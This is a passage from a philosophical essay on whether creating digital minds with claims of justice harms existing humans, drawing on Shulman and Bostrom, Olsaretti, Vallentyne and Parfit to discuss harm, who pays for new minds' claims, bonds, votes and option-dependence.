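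Another account of harm compares how people are doing after an act with how they were doing before. In the running example it agrees with the counterfactual account, but the two can lead to different conclusions. Suppose humans would rise from 100 to 150 without the minds, but only to 120 with them. Creating the minds then leaves humans better off than before, but 30 worse off than they would otherwise have been. The counterfactual account seems better here because it counts the loss of 30, which results from choosing to create the minds.

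On another account, which involves no comparison, to harm people is to put them in a state that is bad in itself, such as pain or hunger. A human at 40 still has a good life, so on this account nobody has harmed the humans, however much they have lost. That seems too lenient, because a thief who takes most of a billionaire's fortune has harmed her even if she remains comfortable.

### Do people lose anything that was theirs?

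A more serious alternative measures harm against what people are entitled to. If the police make someone return a stolen bicycle, he is worse off, but they haven't harmed him in a way he can complain about, because the bicycle was never his. Similarly, if digital minds are entitled as a matter of justice to a share of what humans hold, humans who hand it over lose only what no longer belongs to them.

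This is a good answer to humans who complain about redistribution, but a weaker one to humans who complain about creation. The thief was never entitled to the bicycle, but in A the humans were entitled to everything they had, since there was nobody else to share it with. Creating the minds changed their entitlements. If you end my entitlement to something, it would be odd to say that I have lost nothing because I am no longer entitled to it.

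Still, people's entitlements often change without anybody wronging them. An only child may expect to inherit her parents' house. If they have a second child, she can expect only half of it. She is worse off, but few people would say her parents have wronged her, because she never had a right to remain the only heir. Perhaps existing humans never had a right to remain the only claimants on the world's resources either.

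How far this comparison helps depends on what kind of ownership humans have. The daughter doesn't own the house yet, and her parents were free to leave it to someone else. If she already owned it and her parents had a second child knowing she would have to give up half, her complaint would be much stronger. Existing humans already own many of the things they would have to share. Even if all property is subject to the fair claims of newcomers, that doesn't settle who may create the newcomers, or how many.

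### Losses that nobody has to avoid causing

Even if the humans have been harmed, the harm may be of a kind that people can inflict on each other without doing anything wrong. If a better bakery opens next door to mine, I may lose my customers and my living, but the new baker hasn't wronged me. *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* (Douglas 2015) gives the example of Jane, a student who can't afford the latest textbook but has access to a drug that improves her thinking. If she takes it, her classmates will do worse in competition with her. Since they probably had an unfair advantage already, Douglas thinks it isn't obvious that she has any reason not to impose this harm.

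Digital minds that won customers from human businesses would be a little like Jane or the new baker. But Jane is removing an unfair advantage over someone who already exists, and the humans in A have no such advantage over anyone. Whoever creates digital minds at 20 while humans are at 100 causes the inequality.

Failing to win something also differs from having to give it up. My rival may take my customers, but that doesn't give her a right to my savings. A triggered duty gives digital minds a claim on what humans already have, whether or not the minds have won anything. So fair competition shows that a harm need not be a wrong, but it is a poor model for how such a duty affects humans.

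### A baby on the doorstep

In a closer, everyday case, someone leaves a baby on a stranger's doorstep on a cold night, rings the bell and drives away. The stranger ought to bring the baby inside, keep it warm and call for help. Snow keeps anyone else from coming for two days, so she misses work and spends money on milk. She can complain about the person who left the baby, but not about the baby, who has done nothing wrong. She also can't complain that her duty is too demanding.

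It wouldn't help the person who left the baby to say that the stranger lost time and money through her own later choices. She could have left the baby outside, but that would have been terrible. People who cause a loss can sometimes shift part of the responsibility to someone who later makes a free and wrongful choice. It is much harder to shift it to someone who does what morality requires, especially if they were counting on her to do it. The person who left the baby also can't say that the stranger lost only what she owed the baby, since she owed it only because he left the baby with her.

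The stranger loses two days' pay even if the baby has little to complain about. Suppose the baby is never in danger, the stranger looks after it very well, and it has a better life than it would have had otherwise. Without these assumptions, one might think the real wrong is to the baby, because parents owe their children care and it's dangerous to leave a baby outside.

Another difference is that the baby existed before anyone left it on the doorstep, whereas the act in question creates the digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that humans could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a reactor. Suppose a man runs such a reactor and each baby appears on a neighbour's doorstep. The babies will have good lives and wouldn't have existed if he had left the machine off, but this seems to make no difference to the neighbours' complaint. Shulman and Bostrom expect that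 societies would restrict such reproduction, perhaps by making prospective parents post a bond to cover their children's needs.

The doorstep case supports the claim that if humans have a duty to share with digital minds, whoever created the minds has imposed a burden on those humans. It doesn't show that leaving the baby is always wrong. A mother fleeing from a violent partner might be right to leave her baby with a stranger, though she would still be imposing a burden on the stranger. The case also doesn't show that digital minds have a right to equal welfare. The stranger must save the baby from the cold, but she doesn't have to give it half of her house, and digital minds at 20 already have good lives.

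Even then, only people who didn't take part in the decision can complain. A couple who choose to have a child can't complain that someone else has burdened them with its upkeep. If all 10 humans knowingly create the 90 minds, none of them can complain about the others, although each still ends up 60 worse off. If one of them creates the minds alone, the other nine are in the stranger's position.

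### What if nobody does their duty?

Suppose the stranger sees the baby, closes the door and goes back to bed. She loses no sleep, money or work. If she also feels no guilt, then on a counterfactual account that looks only at her welfare, the person who left the baby has not harmed her. Similarly, if the humans ignore their duty to the digital minds, each human still has 100.

One could argue that the duty is still a burden. Before the minds existed, the humans could keep their 100 without acting unjustly, and now they can't. That is a real loss to someone who cares about acting well, and creating the minds made it unavoidable.

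But this complaint is weak when it comes from people who keep everything. A human who says "you have made me into someone who wrongs digital minds" could have chosen not to wrong them, and the minds at 20 have a much better complaint than he does. If we counted his unfulfilled duty as a large harm to him, we would also have to count a stranger who walks past a baby abandoned in the snow as one of the main victims of the person who abandoned it.

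Douglas's idea of a meta-harm suggests a better way to understand what the humans have lost. In the 2015 article, Douglas says that an increase in liability to permissible harm "might itself be regarded as a harm". His example is super-enhanced beings who introduce political arrangements too complicated for ordinary humans to take part in, much as adults now exclude children from voting. If these beings gained a right to do this, ordinary humans would be less secure even before anyone excluded them.

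A person can have a duty without being liable to harm, since there are some duties that nobody may force us to carry out. But duties of justice are often enforceable. If a government may tax humans to meet the minds' claims, then humans who refuse to share hold their resources less securely than they did in A. If there is a one-in-four chance that a later government will enforce the full transfer of 60 from each human, each faces an expected loss of 15. If the government never acts, they will all keep their 100, but whoever created the minds has still exposed them to a new risk. This complaint disappears too if there is no chance that anyone will enforce the duty and the humans don't intend to fulfill it.

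## Would existing humans end up worse off overall?

In the running example, the digital minds bring nothing with them, so anything they later receive must come from what the humans already had. Real digital minds would probably work, and they might produce more than they could claim. The humans could then give them their just share and still be richer than if nobody had created them. In Douglas's terms, the benefits would compensate for the harm.

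### How much would the minds have to produce?

Call total output without the minds Y₀ and total output with them Y₁, and suppose that humans keep a share s of Y₁. If humans would otherwise receive all of Y₀, they hold more resources with the minds than without them only if

s × Y₁ > Y₀

Now suppose that H humans and D minds each receive the same amount. The humans together get H/(H + D) of the total, and putting this in place of s gives

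Y₁ / Y₀ > 1 + D/H

In the running example, 10 humans start with a total of 1,000, or 100 each. (The example's figures measure welfare, but they can stand for resources here.) Adding 9 digital minds for every human makes 100 individuals. If they divide the total equally, it must reach 10,000 for each human to still get 100, so output must grow more than tenfold for the humans to end up better off.

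If everyone gets an equal share, existing humans gain only if the average digital mind adds more to output than the average human had before. Suppose 10 humans have 100 each and 90 digital minds join them. If each mind adds 150, the total is 14,500 and everyone gets 145. If each adds 50, the total is 5,500 and everyone gets 55, so the humans lose nearly half of what they had even though output has risen more than fivefold. A mind that thinks thousands of times faster than a human might easily add enough, but any minds that people make as companions or game characters also count toward the average and may lower it.

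The condition compares resources, not welfare. Y₁ should exclude the cost of building the minds, and both totals should count things that humans can use. If computation becomes very cheap while land and food become more expensive, humans could have more resources by this measure but live worse.

The condition also treats humans as a single group. A smaller share of a larger total can be worth more, even to people who live by working. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that the fall in workers' share of output accounted for 16% of the growth in US real wages between 1954 and 2019. But Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy in which computers can do all economically valuable work. Wages there settle at the cost of the computing resources that could reproduce the same work. The workers' share of output falls towards zero, so almost everything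 humans kept would come from what they owned.

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) concludes that only policies aimed at the ownership of scarce capital, or the income from it, would reduce inequality among humans. Such policies could give everyone a stake in that capital or tax it to pay for a basic income. None of this work is about machines with their own claims to resources, but it means that existing humans could be no worse off overall even if people who own little end up worse off.

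### What if the minds keep multiplying?

Existing humans would end up much worse off in Shulman and Bostrom's case of an equal basic income that falls below what a human needs to survive. Taxes fund the income, which would support people whose jobs AI has taken, but digital minds that can be copied quickly would have an equal claim on the same budget. A budget that pays 10 humans 100 each could pay them only 1 each after 990 digital minds joined them.

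Digital minds would presumably pay taxes too, but Shulman and Bostrom argue that the budget could still run out because wages fall when workers are easy to copy. If people go on producing minds until a mind earns only what it costs to run, wages fall towards what they call machine subsistence. A new mind then earns just enough to support itself, so it adds a claimant but hardly any surplus to tax. The first minds might each add more than a human used to have, but every mind that adds less than the current equal share makes that share smaller. If minds can spend their payments on making copies, raising the budget also raises the number of claimants.

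This doesn't quite show that the money must run out. When labour becomes very cheap, much of the gain goes to the owners of whatever is still scarce, such as land and energy. A government that taxed those owners heavily could have a much bigger budget than before. But no finite budget would be enough if the number of minds could grow without limit.

The same budget can support more digital minds if the state aims at an equal standard of living instead of equal payments, as in the comparison with disability benefits. Suppose a digital mind needs only a fraction c of what a human needs to live equally well. D minds then cost as much as cD humans, so output has to grow by a factor of more than 1 + cD/H. In Shulman and Bostrom's energy example, a month of human life uses as much energy as 120 months of digital life, so c would be 1/120 if energy were the only expense. With 9 minds per human,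 output would need to grow by only 7.5%, instead of the 900% that equal payments require.

So low living costs strengthen a digital mind's claim from efficiency, but they make its claim from equality cheaper to meet.

The fraction 1/120 comes from a hypothetical case, though, and *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that the paper offers little evidence that digital minds will be cheaper to sustain. Even if the fraction is right, it only delays the problem. With 12,000 minds for every human, output would have to grow more than a hundredfold, so larger payments for costlier needs don't remove the need for restrictions. Shulman and Bostrom think that avoiding the problem would take some combination of favouring humans and limiting how fast digital minds reproduce, for example through bonds or quotas.

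### A ten-thousandth of everything

Shulman and Bostrom are nevertheless optimistic that both groups could do very well. They compare three policies:

- (A) Humans get 100% of resources.
- (B) Super-beneficiaries get 100%.
- (C) Super-beneficiaries get 99.99% and humans get 0.01%.

"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" compares three ways to divide resources: all to humans (A), all to digital minds that gain far more welfare from them (B), or 99.99% to those digital minds and 0.01% to humans (C). Someone who cares only about total welfare would find C about 99.99% as good as B. The paper suggests that from an ordinary human point of view, C may be at least 90% as desirable as A, because digital minds would make the world astronomically wealthy. Since C gives up little from either point of view, it seems wise to settle on it in advance instead of risking A or B.

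If humans keep 0.01% of output (s = 0.0001), output must be at least 10,000 times what it would have been without the minds for humans to have as many resources as they would have had. An economy growing at 3% a year takes a little over 300 years to grow that much, and one growing at 30% a year takes about 35. Shulman and Bostrom can accept this because they expect wealth many orders of magnitude greater than today's, but the policy looks generous only if that growth happens.

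C is also not an equal division unless there are 9,999 digital minds for every human, in which case equal shares would leave humans with 0.01%. In the running example, there are 9 digital minds for every human, so equal shares would leave humans with 10%, a thousand times what they get under C.

The figure of 90% is harder to assess. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* points out that Shulman and Bostrom don't explain how they reach it, and suggests they may be relying on diminishing returns, with further wealth doing little for people who are already rich enough. That is probably right, but ordinary diminishing returns are not enough to produce the figure. Suppose that every tenfold increase in wealth improves a human life by the same amount, starting from the level at which life is barely worth living. Getting 0.01% instead of 100% means four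 fewer of these steps. For four steps to be only a tenth of the total, there must be forty, so under policy A each human would need 10⁴⁰ times as much wealth as at the starting level.

The figure is much easier to reach if human welfare has a ceiling. Suppose welfare is zero at the starting level of wealth, and each doubling of wealth halves the distance to the ceiling. Someone with ten times the starting wealth is then 90% of the way to the ceiling, so C would be about 90% as good as A if A made each human 100,000 times richer than the starting level. The claim therefore depends on whether human lives stop improving much once people are fairly rich.

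There is some reason to doubt this. According to the same post, Bostrom thought in an earlier paper, *Astronomical Waste*, that people might invent new and expensive ways of reaching very high well-being. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* itself contains an example. At low speeds, a digital mind that spends twice as much on hardware gets nearly twice as much subjective life per year. An uploaded human could do the same, and might lose a great deal by receiving 0.01% instead of everything.

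But the existing humans' complaint doesn't depend on whether the figure is 90% or 20%. A and C divide the same enormous total, so the percentage measures how much humans lose by sharing that wealth, not whether they are better off than if the wealth and the minds had never existed.

Humans also have to keep receiving whatever share people agree on. Shulman and Bostrom think ensuring this is harder than describing a good compromise. If digital minds had equal votes and greatly outnumbered humans, they would control taxes and property law and could reduce humans' 0.01% share.

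### How many minds, and how strong their claims?

The break-even condition depends heavily on D, the number of digital minds, for which some forecasts now exist. Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025 for *Futures with Digital Minds*. They included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 experts on AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics.

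The survey's respondents estimated how long after the first digital mind it would take for all digital minds together to match the welfare capacity of various numbers of humans. A being's welfare capacity is, roughly, how much it can be benefited or harmed. Respondents had to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. Their median answers were 1 year to match 1,000 humans, 2 years for a million, 5 years for a billion and 10 years for a trillion.

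*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, by Derek Shiller of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, estimates how many customers would adopt each possible use of digital minds, such as virtual friends, assistants and simulated people. Adding up these estimates gives a median of 4.8 million digital minds in 2030, 253 million in 2035 and 1.34 billion in 2050. The mean for 2050 is 12.1 billion, because a few unlikely scenarios contain huge numbers. A high estimate of 91.3 billion assumes that every use reaches the top of its range at once.

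The table applies the equal-shares condition to these numbers, assuming 8 billion humans. For the survey, it counts a mind with twice a human's welfare capacity as two claimants.

| Forecast | Digital minds or human equivalents | Per human | Output must grow by a factor of more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, median for 2050 | 1.34 billion | 0.17 | 1.2 |
| The same, mean for 2050 | 12.1 billion | 1.5 | 2.5 |
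| The same, high estimate for 2050 | 91.3 billion | 11 | 12 |
| *Futures with Digital Minds*, median, 5 years after the first mind | 1 billion | 0.13 | 1.1 |
| The same, 10 years after the first mind | 1 trillion | 125 | 126 |

If the survey's medians are right, humans would need only modest growth to break even after five years, but after ten years output would have to be 126 times what it would have been without digital minds. If Shiller's median is closer to the truth, a 20% gain in output would be enough as late as 2050.

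No single row deserves much weight. Caviola and Saad say their sample probably overrepresents people who think digital minds are plausible or important. Respondents also had to assume that a digital mind would exist by 2040, though the median respondent gave that only a 40% chance. Opinions varied widely. Among those who didn't answer "never", the mean time to match a trillion humans was about 498 years, not 10.

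Shiller's looser definition creates a different problem, because it counts systems with traits such as stable goals and a consistent personality even though they might not be conscious. It is also hard to say where one system ends and another begins. He notes that a single model on one cluster of chips might hold conversations as a hundred different virtual friends, which he would count as a hundred minds. If they are one mind, an equal division should give them one share. He also assumes that a virtual friend would run for only 6 hours a week, so it might need a twenty-eighth of the computing time of a mind that never stops.

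Neither forecast measures the strength of a digital mind's claims. A being with an enormous capacity for welfare might already be very happy with few resources, in which case equality would give it no claim to more. Claims based on efficiency depend on how much welfare a mind gets from an extra unit of resources, which the survey didn't cover. The median respondent expected minds with over 1,000 times a human's welfare capacity to account for just 7.5% of digital welfare ten years after the first digital mind. This is only weak evidence that claims in the first decade would come mainly from large numbers of digital minds, because the respondents gave few reasons for doubting the arguments that minds with such large capacities are possible.

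The number of digital minds may also depend on what people owe them. In Shiller's account, customers adopt digital minds because they are useful and cheap, but a virtual assistant entitled to an equal share of the world's resources would be expensive. One respondent to the survey suggested that people might decide against creating digital minds to avoid such obligations. Forecasts that ignore these obligations may therefore overestimate how many digital minds there would be if people took those obligations seriously.

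### Better off than in which future?

Suppose the 90 digital minds raise total output from 1,000 to 20,000. At first they receive only their upkeep of 20 each, and the 10 humans keep the remaining 18,200, or 1,820 each. Everyone then agrees to equal shares, and each human ends up with 200.

Each human has gained 100 compared with a world without digital minds, but lost 1,620 compared with a world where the minds exist and nobody makes any transfers. On the counterfactual account, only the first comparison bears on whether *creating* the minds harmed the humans, because the loss of 1,620 comes from redistributing the gains from their creation.

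A human who feels he has lost 1,620 had that money only because the minds worked for nothing beyond their upkeep. An employer who has to start paying people who used to work for her unpaid will be poorer than before, but few of us would use their unpaid labour as the baseline for measuring her losses. The same applies when comparing policies A and C. Humans who receive 0.01% have far less than if they owned everything, but the digital minds produced much of what they would have owned.

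The comparison with a world without digital minds is difficult because Y₀ has to include the growth that would have happened anyway. Much of that growth might come from AI systems that aren't conscious. Shiller thinks specialised tools with little personality or agency may do most cognitive work. Some of the survey's respondents likewise said that economically valuable tasks don't require subjective experience.

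If they are right, humans could have most of the wealth without digital minds' claims on it. Suppose unconscious tools could also have raised output to 20,000. Each human would then have had 2,000 without digital minds, but ends up with 200 after sharing with them. The transfers now leave humans worse off on either comparison, even though they have twice as much as they started with.

Other respondents thought digital minds might emerge as a side effect of building more capable AI. If consciousness comes with the abilities that make AI productive, humans couldn't have had the 20,000 without the minds. They would have had something much closer to the original 1,000, so they would have gained from the minds' creation even after sharing equally.

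## Who should pay for the claims of newly created minds?

If a company creates 90 digital minds and justice requires someone to share resources with them, the company could pay. Other humans would then lose nothing, so creating the minds wouldn't have harmed existing humans in general. Political philosophers have long debated whether parents alone should pay for raising their children or whether people without children should contribute. The question is similar because parents also create people with claims on resources, which may reduce other people's fair shares.

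Olsaretti's *Egalitarian Justice, Population Size and Parents' Responsibility for the Costs of Children* separates the costs of care, such as the time and money it takes to bring up a child, from the costs of "added members", which include whatever justice entitles the child to as an adult. *Fair Play, Coercion, and the Costs of Children*, a reply to her earlier work, observes that most contributors to the debate assume that society should cover the costs of added adults. That assumption matters much more for digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a digital mind could be psychologically mature while still very young, so it might need no upbringing and have all of an adult's claims from the start.

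### The case for making creators pay

In *Equal Justice* (1991), Eric Rakowski argues that parents should pay for their children's claims. He is a luck egalitarian, which means roughly that he wants people to share the losses from bad luck but bear the consequences of their own choices. Particular people are responsible for a new child's existence, so the child isn't bad luck for the whole society to share. Rakowski thinks that if everyone had a fair share before the child arrived, its parents have no right to make the others accept less.

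Steiner and Vallentyne (2009), in *Libertarian Theories of Intergenerational Justice*, imagine two people with 30 units each. If one of them uses up 20 units, he can't plausibly ask to split the remaining 40 equally, because he had a right only to an equal share at the start. Steiner and Vallentyne think it would be just as implausible for him to create another adult, instead of using up the 20 units, and then say that all three people should get 20. Their example fits digital minds better than babies, since digital minds could be created as adults.

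Vallentyne (2002), in *Equality and the Duties of Procreators*, argues that if creators were not responsible for the claims of those they create, somebody could clone millions of people whose lives were barely worth living. Because the clones would have the same equality rights as everyone else, the duty to help them would impoverish everybody. He finds it grossly implausible that people may do this, and concludes that procreators must cover the equality costs of their offspring. He thinks the issues are basically the same for any being with moral standing, including one made in a laboratory.

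The cloning case closely resembles mass-producing digital minds, but it doesn't quite establish Vallentyne's conclusion. A society could also avoid impoverishment by limiting how many clones anyone may make, and then share the costs of those it allows.

Paula Casal and Andrew Williams call the view that parents should bear these costs "Parental Provision". Olsaretti counts them among its defenders for *Equality of resources and procreative justice* (2004), but *Fair Play, Coercion, and the Costs of Children* describes their position as more subtle. On its reading, they think a society may share the costs of children under certain conditions, but justice doesn't require it to. A government could then choose to help the company support its minds, but the company would have no right to the help.

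### What 90 minds would cost their creator

Suppose that one of the 10 humans owns the company and the other nine had no part in its decision.

| Who pays | Each of the nine other humans | The owner | Each digital mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| All 10 humans | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| The owner alone | 100 | pays 2,400 | 100 |

If everyone must contribute, each of the nine loses 60 because of somebody else's decision. If the owner must endow the minds fully, the nine lose nothing, and although she may lose a great deal, she accepted that loss when she created the minds.

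To protect the other nine humans completely, the owner has to endow the minds with enough to bring them up to 100. If she brought them up only to 40, the level everyone reaches by sharing, the other humans would still be at 100 and the minds could ask them for more. The same holds in Olsaretti's example, in which a parent and a non-parent have 30 units each. If they share the cost of a child, all three end up with 20, but if the parent pays alone, the child gets 30 and the parent is left with nothing.

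In the running example, humans give up 1 for every 3 that the minds gain. Raising 90 minds from 20 to 100 is a gain of 7,200, so humans would have to give up 2,400, but the 10 humans have only 1,000 between them. The owner has 100 and could endow three minds by giving up 80 of it. Unless she has other wealth, or the minds earn enough to cover their own endowments, Parental Provision forbids her to create all 90. It also forbids human parents to have a child they can't provide for without reducing other people's shares.

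It may also be hard to say who the creator is. Vallentyne's "procreative parents" are the people who bear ultimate responsibility for a child's existence, and they can include fertility doctors and would-be guardians who arrange the birth. By the same reasoning, a customer who orders a digital companion might owe part of its endowment, and so might the nine other humans if they had all placed orders.

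### Is the cost the company's doing?

The owner might say that she only made the minds, and that principles of justice are what require other humans to share resources with them. In a society where nobody owed anything to newcomers, making the minds would have taken nothing from other humans. Thoma (2012), in *Luck Egalitarianism and Procreation*, points out that many of the costs of children do arise from their rights to equality.

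A company that creates digital minds knowing what justice requires can't treat those requirements as an outside event that happened to make its product costly. If I dig a hole in the pavement and the law obliges the council to fence it off, the council spends money partly because of the law, but I should still pay for the fence.

But a digital mind is more like a child than a hole. Olsaretti (2017), in *Children as negative externalities?*, argues that having children is special, so we can't treat it like other choices whose costs people must bear. In her later chapter, she explains that parents create people who have obligations of justice as well as claims. If the digital minds later became richer than the humans, they might owe the humans a transfer. It would seem unfair to charge the company when its minds are poor but give it no credit when they are rich.

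Thoma hesitates for a different reason. She thinks it unacceptable to make parents pay the full costs of equality when they have been victims of an unequal society. In reply to a similar worry, Vallentyne says that people who started life with poor prospects are already entitled to help, and that this help takes the costs of their children into account. His reply works only if they actually receive the help. Thoma's objection might excuse a poor and isolated person who made one digital companion from paying the full costs, but it wouldn't excuse a rich company.

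### Should minds have claims only on their makers?

Olsaretti rejects Parental Provision partly because it implies that people without children owe nothing to future generations. If nobody's share may shrink to provide for a newcomer, then ideally each of us has a claim to a fair share only against our own parents, and people without children could use up as many natural resources as they liked. She thinks this abandons the egalitarian commitment that citizens should share one another's fate.

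With digital minds, the result would be at least as unattractive. A mind could claim its fair share only from the company that made it, and humans who made no minds could waste the energy that the minds would need.

Vallentyne's version avoids some of these problems. He thinks procreators owe their offspring only a life worth living, which the minds at 20 already have. Equality gives the minds a claim to more, but they hold it against everyone. The nine humans must therefore help them, but can then ask the company for compensation. The minds are full members of society from the start, and the company still pays if it can afford to.

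Olsaretti also asks what people without children are entitled to. Most of what a society distributes comes from continuing cooperation, which would end if nobody had children. For example, other people's children pay for a childless pensioner's pension. Olsaretti thinks he has no right to benefit from them at all, so he can't complain that he would have benefited more if people had had fewer. He could complain only if other people's children made him worse off overall, which would rarely be true.

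This objection is strong against the pensioner but weak against the humans in the running example. They had 100 each before any digital mind existed, so they aren't asking to keep something that digital minds produced. Olsaretti grants that the complaint may seem defensible when people only want to keep what they would have had anyway. But if the economy later came to depend on digital minds, humans who complained about the next million minds would be more like the pensioner.

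### Paying for what one benefits from

If the minds benefit everyone, it may be unfair to make the company bear the whole cost. Rolf George argued similarly about parents in 1987: children grow up to pay for pensions and maintain society, but because they are free people, their parents can't keep the returns. Others have defended cost-sharing with a principle of fair play, under which people who benefit from a cooperative scheme should do their part in it.

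The principle is controversial. Robert Nozick imagined neighbours who take turns producing a radio programme that everyone enjoys, and denied that a neighbour who would rather not take part is obliged to do so. Casal and Williams questioned whether parents and non-parents are engaged in any cooperative venture. Olsaretti (2013), in *Children as Public Goods?*, argues instead that non-parents should help with the costs of children because the state deliberately uses taxes and pensions to pass the benefits of children on to everyone.

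*Fair Play, Coercion, and the Costs of Children* objects that children will also draw benefits from the welfare system, so their parents may not have provided it with a net benefit. The same is true of digital minds, since a mind that pays 30 in tax and receives 40 in public money has not made other taxpayers richer.

A company, unlike most parents, may also be able to keep what its minds produce. If it sells their work and keeps the profits, it has a weak case for asking the public to pay for their fair shares. If the minds keep their wages, pay taxes and are free to leave, the company is more like a parent and has a stronger case for public help. But few companies would make minds on those terms unless they could charge for making them.

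Even a good argument for sharing the cost may not justify sharing all of it. Shields (2025), in *Children as Public Goods*, objects that political theorists have asked who should share the costs of children but not how much they should contribute. Suppose the minds' work raises each human from 100 to 105. Fairness might require the humans to return part of the 5, but it could hardly require them to give up 65, which would leave them at 40. Only the minds' own claim to equality could justify that loss, not the company's claim to be repaid.

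### What if the company can't pay?

Companies go bankrupt, and shareholders usually lose no more than they invested. An owner could take out the profits, close the company and leave 90 minds with unmet claims. According to Olsaretti, defenders of Parental Provision can accept that everyone must then step in. They would call this an injustice to non-parents, but one that avoids a greater injustice to the children. Shields treats the case of parents who die or can't afford to pay as a separate question. That is the important question for the nine humans, because if the company fails, they are like the stranger who finds a baby on the doorstep and never traces the person who left it.

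As a precaution, Shulman and Bostrom suggest requiring creators to post a bond before making any minds. They argue that if such a rule would be acceptable for humans who could reproduce as quickly as software, a similar rule may be acceptable for digital minds. A bond protects bystanders better than a right to sue because the money is set aside before any claimants exist.

The right size for the bond is hard to determine, partly because a digital mind might never die of old age. If it needs 1,000 a year and savings earn 2% after inflation, a bond of 50,000 will support it indefinitely. If its fair share grows with the economy at 1% a year, the bond has to be 100,000, because half of the interest must be reinvested. If its fair share grows as fast as savings do, no finite bond is enough.

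A bond that covers only needs would also leave the inequality in place. The minds at 20 may have everything they need and still have a claim against humans at 100.

### Minds that make more minds

Suppose the company pays in full, and the minds then start copying themselves. If their number doubles every month, 90 minds become 368,640 in a year. No company could have set aside enough for all of them.

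Under Parental Provision, each mind that makes a copy has to provide for it. In Olsaretti's example, a child who received 30 units from a parent must pass on all 30 to their own child. A digital mind that did this might be unable to pay for the hardware it runs on. The rule needn't stop all population growth, though. Olsaretti quotes Bruce Ackerman's example of a spaceship with a million people and a million grains of manna, an all-purpose resource. The people may have two million children if they first invest the manna so that at least two million grains will be available to distribute when the children grow up. Digital minds could likewise save before copying themselves, or post bonds of their own.

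If digital minds create new minds and don't pay for them, it isn't clear whether the company that made the first minds should. Few people think grandparents should have to pay for their grandchildren. But Vallentyne thinks procreators can be liable when their adult offspring violate other people's rights, to the extent that the procreators contributed to the risk. A company that designed minds to want as many copies of themselves as possible would have contributed a great deal, and would have less of an excuse than a company whose minds simply turned out to want families.

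### Claims that money can't meet

Parental Provision works least well for resources in fixed supply, such as land. Suppose each of the 10 humans owns a tenth of the world's land. If the company's owner divides her tenth equally among the 90 minds, each gets one nine-hundredth of the world's land, whereas an equal division among all 100 individuals would give each one-hundredth. If every mind were entitled to a full tenth, the 90 minds would need nine times as much land as exists. The owner could provide a full tenth to only one mind, and she would have to give up all her land to do it.

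She might offer the minds something else of equal value, or buy land from the other humans. If those humans are free to refuse and choose to sell, they have no obvious complaint. But some egalitarians may think that everyone is entitled to an equal share of the natural resources themselves. On that view, the humans would have to give up most of their land whatever she offered them.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a society might issue a fixed number of reproductive permits, which could help by limiting how many ways it has to divide its resources. But a quota doesn't determine who pays. If the government issues 90 permits and everyone shares the costs, each human still loses 60. One country's quota also can't stop another country from creating billions of minds. Olsaretti reports that John Rawls thought it unjust to make one people pay for another's choice to have a large population. Rawls's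 view would protect the more cautious country's wealth but leave the minds in the other country with less.

It is harder still to give new minds votes without reducing the influence of existing people. If one of ten humans makes 90 copies of herself and each copy has a vote, she and her copies control 91 of the 100 votes. Shulman and Bostrom propose that people who duplicate themselves might have to share their voting power with the copies. She and her copies would then each have one ninety-first of a vote, and the other nine humans would keep their 90% of the votes.

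This seems fair if a copy is the same person as the original, which Shulman and Bostrom leave open. It also removes an incentive to make copies just to win elections. But it is much less attractive for minds that aren't copies of anyone. They may disagree with their creator, and nobody suggests that human children should split their parents' votes. A company has no vote to share. If the new minds have the same standing as humans, giving each of them a tiny fraction of a vote is a serious inequality that they did nothing to cause. If they have full votes, the company could pay the nine humans for their lost influence, but the new majority could tax the payment away.

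Shulman and Bostrom also discuss designing minds that would support existing humans' rights and privileges. They acknowledge that people might object to engineering a child's preferences this way, but note that digital minds differ because programmers may have to give them some preferences, and might be able to add this one without causing the inner conflict it could cause in a human. Such minds would be less of a threat to humans' property. But they might still be entitled to more than they asked for, and a company that would otherwise have to pay them has an incentive to make minds that don't ask.

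## Can creation be acceptable alone but wrong when redistribution can follow?

Suppose the company that made the minds has no money, so the nine humans who had no part in the decision can expect to fall from 100 to 40. They might say that they wouldn't object to the minds' existence if nobody could raise them above 20. They object because sharing is possible and justice will require it. This can sound inconsistent, since they accept A+ in one case and reject it in the other, although every life in A+ goes equally well in both.

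The philosopher David Boonin-Vail offers them a way to be consistent, as long as they are talking about choices. Boonin-Vail (1996), in *Don't stop thinking about tomorrow*, sets a new paradox beside Parfit's. As Parfit reports it, most people would believe that

- choosing A+ is no worse than choosing A,
- choosing B is better than choosing A+, and
- choosing B is worse than choosing A.

These are Parfit's three beliefs, applied to choices instead of outcomes, and they seem to conflict in the same way. Boonin-Vail thinks that the paradox about choices is the one that threatens our moral convictions, and that he can solve it. If he is right, Parfit's paradox about outcomes could stay unsolved without much harm to those convictions.

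His solution is to qualify the belief about A+. Choosing A+ is no worse than choosing A if these are the only options, but it may be worse if B is also possible. The three beliefs are then consistent. When all three outcomes are possible, A can be the best choice, B the next best and A+ the worst. The solution relies on option-dependence, the claim that whether one choice is worse than another can depend on which other options are available. Parfit calls this the Deontic Claim and accepts it.

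### One arm or two

Boonin-Vail defends option-dependence with a complicated principle about choosing between future populations, but Parfit thinks a simpler case is enough. Suppose you can either do nothing or save a stranger from losing an arm by making a sacrifice that is great, but smaller than the stranger's loss. Saving the arm would be admirable, but the sacrifice is large enough that you may refuse. Now suppose you could also save both of the stranger's arms by making the same sacrifice. Saving only one would then be perverse, and Parfit thinks it would be wrong, but you may still do nothing. Since acting wrongly is worse than acting permissibly, saving one arm is now a worse choice than saving none, although it was a better choice before.

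An act consequentialist, who thinks we should always bring about the best outcome, will disagree. On that view, doing nothing is wrong from the start and is worse than saving one arm whatever the other options are. Someone who judges outcomes by total welfare will likewise rank B above A+ and A+ above A, whether or not all three are available. But Parfit only needs to show that option-dependence is coherent, and the example does that.

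### A child who could have been healthier

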